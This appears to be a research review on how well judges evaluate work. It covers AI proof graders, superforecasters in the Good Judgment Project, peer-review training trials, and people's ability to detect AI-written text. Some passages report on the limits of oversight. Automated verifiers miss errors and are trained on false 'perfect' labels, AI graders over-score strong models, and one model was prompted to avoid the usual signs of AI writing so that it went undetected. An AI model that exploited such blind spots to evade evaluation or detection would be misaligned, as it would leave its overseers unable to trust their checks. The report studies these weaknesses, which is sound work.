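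In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. Experts did mark the finished model's competition entries. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

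Repeating the critique helps most with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If one critique has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent critiques have a 99.9% chance. If the verifier never detects that kind of error, 64 critiques are as useless as one. The automatic procedure then labels the proof as perfect, and the next verifier is trained on that label. Expert marks on a sample of the proofs that passed would reveal this kind of error, so there is a good case for keeping some experts even when the automatic labels look sound.

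### AI graders compared with mathematicians

Mathematicians agree about proofs more than most professionals agree about their work. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites agreement of about 90.4% when graders mark competition proofs simply right or wrong. If their errors are independent, each grader is right about 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 82% for the professionals in OpenAI's GDPval. Whether a proof is correct is about as clear a criterion as any task offers, but graders agree less when they award partial credit.

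*GTBench* (2026) had experts and an AI judge mark graduate-level proofs in graph theory. Agreement between experts ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.77, depending on the pair of experts and how the models had been prompted. Agreement between the AI judge and each expert ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, which is within the range for pairs of experts. The judge seemed to have trouble with subtle mistakes about definitions in long proofs, which an inexperienced human reader would also be likely to miss.

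*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison between an AI grader and teaching assistants. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 86.7% of their verdicts about the quality of students' solutions, while the graduate assistants and the AI grader agreed on 67.3%. When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The AI grader often found the error but marked it more harshly, and it sometimes marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's. Such a grader might be more useful for pointing out errors than for awarding marks.

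With proofs by strong models, AI graders can instead be too generous. In *MathNet* (2026), human experts gave GPT-5's solutions an average of 76.8%, while four AI graders averaged 87.1%, each scoring them higher than the experts did. For Claude Opus 4.5 the averages nearly matched, at 46.0% from the AI graders and 46.8% from the experts, but only because one AI grader's 72% offset another's 31%. The test had just 35 problems, so the exact gaps mean little. The AI graders still ranked the models in broadly the same order as the experts.

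A grader that is accurate enough to rank models can still be too error-prone to rely on when announcing solutions to open problems. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and 400 of its proofs are sound. A grader that is right 95% of the time will accept 380 of the sound proofs and 180 of the unsound ones, so nearly a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong. If two such graders made independent mistakes, requiring them to agree would cut the accepted unsound proofs to 9 and keep 361 sound ones, but if they made the same mistakes, all 180 unsound proofs would still be accepted.

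*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found this trade-off in practice. Requiring unanimity made acceptances more reliable, but a majority vote accepted more of the sound proofs. The best cheap models also matched the leading ones on pass-or-fail agreement at 1% to 10% of the cost. Extra AI graders are therefore affordable, but the overlap in their errors limits how much they help. Lean doesn't have this problem, which is a strong reason to formalise the most important results.

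### Correct proofs that nobody understands yet

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for having reached it. A famous problem used to be solved only when someone had a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. When AI mass-produces verdicts of "true" or "false", a solved problem is no longer a reliable sign that anyone has gained this understanding.

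Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but disagreed that AI proofs threaten it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he noted that the classification of finite simple groups was already too much for any one person to absorb. He thinks many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI system's output, as they have with human work, and that this isn't necessarily a defect. Nguyen's employer builds such systems, but his historical point doesn't depend on where he works.

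A correct proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, including that a certain fast test for prime numbers never fails. Alpöge's code proves a form of the hypothesis strong enough for many of these results, so they no longer depend on an assumption. Mathematicians also know that the proof is worth trying to understand, which they would not know about a 250,000-page manuscript that might be wrong.

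Understanding the proof is taking much longer than certifying it did. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, and a day after the machine checks had all passed, his draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

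How much expert evaluation oversight needs depends on what the evaluator has to certify. A few people who can read the formal statement are enough to certify that a theorem is true, but judging whether the result is new, important or worth building on takes mathematicians who know the field. Lean gives those mathematicians more to judge by increasing the supply of correct results, and rushed formalisation could add to their work further. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject but warn that a careless one could do lasting damage.

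The medallists also worried about where future mathematicians will come from. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 explained in its report on the declaration, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), that mathematicians set students problems largely to develop the abilities research requires. If AI systems solve the problems students would have learned from, fewer people may acquire the judgement needed to notice one wrong definition in a 5,600-line set.

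## Selecting and training forecasters in prediction tournaments

In most professions it is hard to tell whether people learned good judgement or already had it, because nobody records how often their judgements are right. Forecasting is an exception, because researchers can check whether each event happened by the deadline instead of relying on a colleague's opinion of the forecaster. The best data come from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Irving and Askell had these results in mind when they proposed looking for superjudges.

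### The Good Judgment Project and the Brier score

Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

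The forecasters were volunteers who needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Those who answered at least 25 questions in a year received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however accurate they were. The project's results therefore describe differences among educated people who were interested enough to take part for very little money.

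IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

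p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 80% but reports 100% should expect a score of 0.20, instead of the 0.16 they would expect from reporting 80%. The project used an older version of the score that counts "yes" and "no" separately, which makes it twice as large, so the figures below are half of those it published.

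A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods in which such deaths had occurred, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams' approach was sound, but this became clear in the scores only over many more questions.

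### Training, teams and practice

The project assigned people at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The main training module took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. This table gives average scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

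| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, people with training alone had scores 8% lower than those with neither training nor a team. Scores were 18% lower for people with a team alone and 28% lower for people with both. These comparisons are rough because people chose which questions to answer, but the effects of training and teamwork held up in both years when the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

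In each of the tournament's four years, training helped people who worked alone, whose scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained people. The training module never took much more than an hour, and people took it at the start of a season of about nine months. They could reread it, so the results don't show how long a single reading would help. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points out that trained people also made more forecasts per question, which may explain part of the gain. But Mellers, Ungar and colleagues still found an effect of training after controlling for the number and timing of forecasts.

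It is less clear which lessons helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could label their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo notes that only one label, for comparing an event with similar past events, was associated with significantly better forecasts. Labels for political reasoning, such as considering the influence of institutions, were not. However, the labels were self-reported, and forecasters may have found comparisons most easily for events that were easy to predict anyway.

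Discussion clearly helped in this tournament, but it did not help the judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment. One likely reason is that those judges had all read the same debate, while the tournament's team members could each bring news that the others had missed. The teams also had months to work together and instruction in how to criticise constructively. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. This group did better than people who worked alone without that information but worse than teams, so some of the benefit may come just from knowing what others think.

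The evidence that practice improves accuracy is weaker. Both trained and untrained forecasters became more accurate over the course of each season, but people who returned after an earlier season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. The tournament also cannot show how much outcome feedback helps, because the project told all its forecasters their scores and so had no comparison group.

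### How the project found its superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups, roughly the top 2% overall. It called these 60 people "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12. Each experimental group supplied the same number, so being in a trained group or a team did not improve anyone's chance of selection. About 37 people had started the project for each superforecaster selected.

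Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters kept their accuracy two years in a row. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. That year, they were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

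According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. With that correlation, people picked for one year's results should keep about 65% of their lead in the next, but the superforecasters as a group kept all of theirs. By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the lead came from lasting differences between people, and the other third from something about the second year.

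Better teammates, the new title or harder work could explain the superforecasters' performance in the second year. They answered 95 questions each that year and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 61 questions and 1.6 forecasts for members of ordinary teams. That implies about 740 forecasts each instead of about 100. The project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who continued as before, so the three explanations cannot be separated. Mellers also concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly developed.

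In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues found evidence of lasting skill outside the elite teams too. They excluded the superforecasters and studied 743 other people who took part in both years. They ranked these people after the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had answered about 15. The 100 best and the 100 worst remained about half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. Some of that gap probably reflects training and teams, since many people stayed in the same experimental group throughout. Even so, a fairly short record on real questions was enough to identify people who would do better later.

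### What intelligence and thinking style predicted

Tests of ability and personality were much less informative. A combined measure of intelligence had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between forecasters. Political knowledge did equally well. A questionnaire on open-minded thinking reached only 0.10. Mellers, Stone and colleagues also combined the measures into groups:

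| Information about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 | 10% |
| Training and teamwork | 0.34 | 12% |
| How often they revised forecasts and how long they deliberated | 0.54 | 29% |
| All of these | 0.64 | 41% |

The volunteers were already well above average in intelligence, and a test predicts less within a group whose members have similar scores, so intelligence might matter more in the general population. But the superforecasters' average was only at about the 80th percentile, an IQ of just under 115, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). The correlation between accuracy and scores on a test of pattern recognition fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. This may be because practice partly makes up for lower ability, although the later questions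 might also have depended less on that ability.

Revising forecasts was the best single predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, but it partly measures who kept up with the news. It did not predict the accuracy of people's first forecasts. An evaluator who gives one verdict on a finished piece of work has no later news to use, so the 29% in the table is probably too high for that kind of judging. A trial on questions with known answers looks more useful for choosing evaluators than an intelligence test or a personality questionnaire.

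### Why the forecasts improved

Forecasters can go wrong because they have too little information, lean consistently in one direction (bias), or are swayed at random by irrelevant details (noise). *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each contributed, using the project's data.

They illustrate the difference with coins. A researcher tosses two fair coins and asks for the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.19. A forecaster who sees the first coin will say 0% or 50%, and this information lowers the average score to 0.125. Another forecaster sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first. This person also says 0% or 50%, but the forecasts are noise, and the average score rises to 0.25. A biased forecaster who sees no coins but believes they land heads 60%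 of the time will say 36% and average 0.20.

Real forecasts mix all three, so Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. It divides the improvement in the Brier score as follows:

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals with untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams with trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
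| Superforecaster teams with trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

The project designed its training to correct biases, but almost all of the benefit came from less noisy forecasts. This is partly because the model counts overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for consistently overestimating or underestimating the probability of change. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate could also include systematic errors that their model doesn't represent, although they tested the model on simulated data and think this is unlikely.

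Noise is the easiest kind of error to remove without training anyone. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. An organisation that already averages many judgements may therefore gain less from training each forecaster than one would expect from the individual scores. Teams and superforecasters also had more information and less bias. Simple averaging does little to improve either, so they may be worth paying for even when ordinary judgements are plentiful.

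About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the scoring encouraged this because superforecasters were trying to come first. A forecaster who reports 0.5% for an event they think is 5% likely will usually score slightly better, but will take a heavy penalty in the rare case that it happens. Honest forecasts earn the best Brier score on average, but a forecaster who cares only about topping the leaderboard may still gain by exaggerating.

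### When experience produces skill

Many professionals make predictions for decades without becoming good at it. Daniel Kahneman, who studied biases in judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of experienced professionals, tried to work out when experience can be trusted. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), names two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

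Firefighting and much of medicine are regular enough for people to learn from experience. Poker is too, despite the luck involved, because good play reliably improves a player's chances. Kahneman and Klein considered the future price of a single share and political events in the distant future practically unpredictable. Years of forecasting such things can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

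Tetlock's earlier research on political experts fits this account. Between 1987 and 2003 he collected experts' forecasts, some for five years ahead, on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence. According to Kokotajlo, many of the experts did worse than chance and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, such as one that extended past trends. Those who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worst, while "foxes", who drew on many small ideas, did better. In the later tournament, though, people's ratings of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict their accuracy.

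The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had better conditions for learning. Most of their questions were about events months away instead of years, and they got a clear answer and a score for each one. The answers often came slowly, but forecasters had time to look things up and calculate, so they did not have to rely on the kind of intuition Kahneman and Klein wrote about.

Intelligence analysts had subject knowledge but often lacked this feedback. Mellers, Stone and colleagues point out that analysts often express forecasts in words too vague to score, and that criticism for missing one threat makes them quicker to report the next. Tetlock said, in a passage Kokotajlo quotes, that the project beat a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. Many people who grade AI systems' work may be in the same position as the analysts. They have credentials and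 practice, but open-ended work seldom produces an outcome that shows whether they were right.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI progress

The project tested people on a wide range of political and economic questions, and those who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. This does not establish whether the skill extends to science and technology. Kokotajlo warned in 2019 that the results were not direct evidence of how predictable advanced AI would be.

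The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants estimated long-term risks to humanity and answered nearer-term questions, and they could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar estimates, but they did not. The median expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

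By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. That is a good result for the superforecasters, who were generalists competing with specialists. But the overall record gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the long-term risks.

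Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, however, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did far better than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad exam) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Giving exactly those probabilities to events that then happened would produce Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.57, where lower is better.

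These scores look terrible, but they come from only a few closely related questions. If language models improve faster than expected, they are likely to beat forecasts on several benchmarks at once, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake that was counted several times. Experts were also badly wrong, and their knowledge helped but not nearly enough to make them reliable.

The superforecasters' usual habits may have hurt their accuracy. Satopää and colleagues estimate that the status quo changed in only about one in five of the Good Judgment Project's questions, and most forecasters gave change too high a probability. People who started from past frequencies and were sceptical of dramatic change did well on those questions. But past frequencies are too low when a field is speeding up, and the same scepticism leads to underestimates. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has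 tested it on the tournament's participants.

An organisation that needs verdicts in an unfamiliar field and can't find specialists could reasonably start with proven forecasters, since their overall accuracy matched the experts'. Their record may not carry over to every subject, so a sensible check would be to give both forecasters and specialists a few dozen questions from the new field that will have answers within months, then give more weight to whichever group scores better. The Good Judgment Project could start to tell strong forecasters from weak ones after about 15 answers each, but the questions in a new field would need to not all depend on the same trend. For a question such as the risk of extinction by 2100, the organisation would have to rely on scores from shorter-term questions, and good short-term forecasters may not be good at long-term ones.

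## Trials of training for peer reviewers and for readers of AI-written text

Training trials have had very different results for peer reviewers, who assess papers submitted to journals and conferences, and for readers who guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Feedback is one likely reason, in line with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience. Readers can learn the answer immediately, and forecasters eventually find out what happened, but peer reviewers usually learn only what the editor decided, and the editor may be wrong. The trials also differed in how long people practised and who took part.

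### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, created right answers by planting errors. They took three published reports of medical trials, disguised their origin, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, agreed to take part. The trial had four steps:

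1. Everyone reviewed the first paper without training.
2. One randomly chosen group attended a full-day workshop on what the editors wanted and how to appraise a medical trial. A second group worked through similar material at home, and a third had no training.
3. Two to three months later, the reviewers received the second paper.
4. About six months after the training, they received the third.

The table shows how many of the nine major errors the average reviewer found. The figure for the first paper comes from *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) and is an average across all three groups, which hardly differed at that point.

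| Group | First paper | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.58 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.58 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Study at home | 2.58 | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Some papers may have been harder than others, so the fair comparison is between groups on the same paper. On the second paper, training helped reviewers find up to one more error, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to condemn the paper.

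By the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' first results and the number of comparisons. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent. Their conclusion may overstate how much the benefit faded, because both trained groups were still ahead by about half an error or more.

Training also changed what reviewers recommended. All the papers deserved rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the untrained group. On the third, 91% of the home-study group did, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Training may have improved reviewers' judgement or only made them stricter. The trial included no sound papers, so it can't show how often trained reviewers would reject good work.

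Adding reviewers might increase the number of errors found more than this training did. If all nine errors were equally easy to spot, two untrained reviewers would together find 9 × (1 − 0.763²), or about 3.8 errors on the second paper, compared with 3.14 for one reviewer who had studied at home. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because both reviewers would tend to find the easier errors. Reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, so a day-long workshop takes about as much time as several extra reviews and would be worthwhile only if its effect lasted over many papers.

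The reviewers expected more, with about four in five people in each trained group thinking that their reviews would improve. An organisation that judged its training by asking participants would have thought it a success.

### Longer training, mentoring and editors' ratings

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, combined ten randomised trials covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). It concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement. Most of the trials were small, and it had little confidence in most of the evidence.

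Only one trial in the review measured whether reviewers found errors. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures match Schroter and colleagues' third paper when its two trained groups are combined. The difference is 0.55 errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.90, so a small benefit probably lasted six months.

A day of training may be too short, and Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) tested a longer program in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* Over four years, they randomly assigned new reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive either the usual written guidance or the guidance plus a mentor, a senior reviewer who discussed each of their first three reviews with them. The 24 people who completed the mentoring did no better afterwards than the 22 in the comparison group. With so few people,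 the trial could have missed a modest effect.

A mentor can pass on good habits but may not know which of a paper's claims are wrong. Other trials at the same journal gave reviewers the editor's rating of their review as feedback, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Reviewers could learn from the rating whether the editor liked their review, but not whether they had missed an error. Combined, the trials of training, mentoring and feedback showed no effect on the quality of reviews, although their results varied a lot.

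Schroter and colleagues planted errors to measure how well reviewers found them. They could also have told reviewers which errors they had missed, but they do not mention using the errors to teach. A course in which reviewers check a series of papers and learn what they missed right after each one would better test whether feedback helps.

Much longer education might work too. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But the training wasn't randomly assigned, so those people may have been more careful readers to begin with. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that by the time researchers start reviewing papers, it may be too late to teach them how. It also cites evidence that reviewers' performance can decline over time, so experience alone doesn't reliably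 improve reviewing.

### Two committees judging the same papers

Reviewers could in principle learn from whether a paper is eventually accepted. Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, show how poor that signal is. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the first experiment, which they had run. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported the second and compared the two:

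| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Disagreement between committees | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, close to the rough estimate of 0.36 for the physicians who graded HealthBench. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these withdrawals count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

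A reviewer learns little when a paper they recommended is accepted, because another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A rejection is more informative. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments without becoming noticeably less consistent, so hurried recruitment of reviewers is probably not the main cause of the inconsistency.

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each score into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. With strictness removed, the other two parts each accounted for about half of the variation. They don't think organisers should try to eliminate differences of opinion, because committees can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all choose papers by counting the references.

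Later outcomes don't give reviewers much useful feedback either. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later. Scores did predict citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Citations are also a crude measure of quality, and reviewers would have to wait years for them.

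In 2021 the organisers also showed committee leaders what the other committee had written about papers on which the two disagreed. In 48% of responses, the leaders said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right. Some disagreements were factual, such as when only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof. But a second opinion rarely changed anyone's mind, perhaps because nothing established which opinion was correct.

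### AI feedback on reviews

AI systems can now comment on a review while the reviewer still has time to change it. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference. They randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system checked for vague criticisms, questions the submission had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, and reviewers could ignore it.

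Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the comparison group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues had chosen those cases from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions. Feedback had no significant effect on average scores or the share of papers the conference accepted (32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without).

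The trial shows that AI feedback makes some reviews clearer and more specific, but not that it makes reviewers better at finding errors. The system only asked reviewers to improve points they had already made. It rarely told them they had misunderstood the paper, because such feedback required certainty and a quotation of the relevant passage. The trial also did not test whether people later wrote better reviews without help, which training would have to achieve.

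*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also tested assistance, in an experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference that received more than 24,000 submissions that year. The organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

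The policies had almost identical results. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the comparison less informative. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a way the policy forbade.

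Neither experiment measured how many errors reviewers missed, and the number may be large. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Other conferences are testing AI in different roles. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes AAAI's pilot as the first full-scale live study of AI-written reviews at a major conference. The pilot examined what AI can contribute to reviewing and did not try to train human reviewers.

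### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Early attempts to train people to recognize AI-written text failed, even though whether an AI wrote a text has a definite answer and researchers can produce as many examples as they need. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of five short stories, news articles or recipes. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from the newer GPT-3.

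They then gave 1,170 other workers one of three kinds of short training: written advice, three practice texts with the answers explained, or three pairs of texts to compare. Practice texts worked best, but accuracy reached only 55%. The training did shift people's attention towards what a text said, which rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons they gave, and away from grammar and style. Three examples were apparently enough to correct some wrong ideas about AI writing but not to teach people to recognise it.

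These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and few of the workers in 2021 can have read much AI-written text. By 2025 some people had read a lot of it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge articles of up to about 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and AI models wrote the other half using the same headlines.

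Four of the freelancers didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. The other five often used language models for writing and editing. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93% of the AI ones and mistook only 3% to 4% of the human ones. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles they judged over five rounds. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

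The near-perfect record belongs to the panel as a whole, and a single member could do much worse. One of the five caught 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of articles by o1-Pro, a newer model. When o1-Pro was also instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, this person caught none. They had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which no longer worked. The other four looked at different clues, such as the flow of the article or whether quotations sounded natural, and their votes overrode the mistakes.

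#### What immediate feedback achieved

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*) ran a kind of trial missing from the peer review studies. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o the other. A random half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the rest learned their results only at the end.

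People with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time and those without it 55.4%. Only the feedback group improved as it went along. According to the fitted trend, someone who started at 55% would reach about 74% by the last pair. Nobody told participants what to look for, so they had to work it out from the answers.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and were then right less than half the time. People with feedback were usually right when they were very confident. Giving confident evaluators more weight would therefore have favoured wrong answers in the group without feedback.

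Participants were falsely confident partly because they assumed the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the AI passage more readable about 70% of the time. Without feedback they had no reason to drop the assumption, and a few people used a bad rule consistently enough to score well below chance.

### Feedback, practice or selection

The table compares how often individual readers were right. Guessing gives 50% in every row. The figures for Russell and colleagues are averages of accuracy on human and AI articles in the first round.

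| Readers | Practice with known answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, untrained, GPT-3 | None | 49.9% |
| Clark and colleagues, best training | 3 texts | 55% |
| Milička and colleagues, no immediate feedback | None | 55.4% |
| Milička and colleagues, immediate feedback | Up to 17 pairs | 65.1% |
| Russell and colleagues, little or no AI writing | None in the study | about 52% |
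| Russell and colleagues, frequent AI writing | None in the study, but much at work | about 94% |

The pattern suggests that accuracy rises with practice, but only the comparisons within each study are fair. The texts differed across studies in length, language and the model that wrote them, and some studies asked readers to compare two passages, which is easier than judging one alone.

The last group had received a kind of feedback before the study began. People who ask a model for a draft and then edit it know that a model wrote the text. Each draft is in effect a labelled example, and someone who does this every day sees thousands. Reviewers may assess papers for years without similar feedback, because they don't find out which errors they missed.

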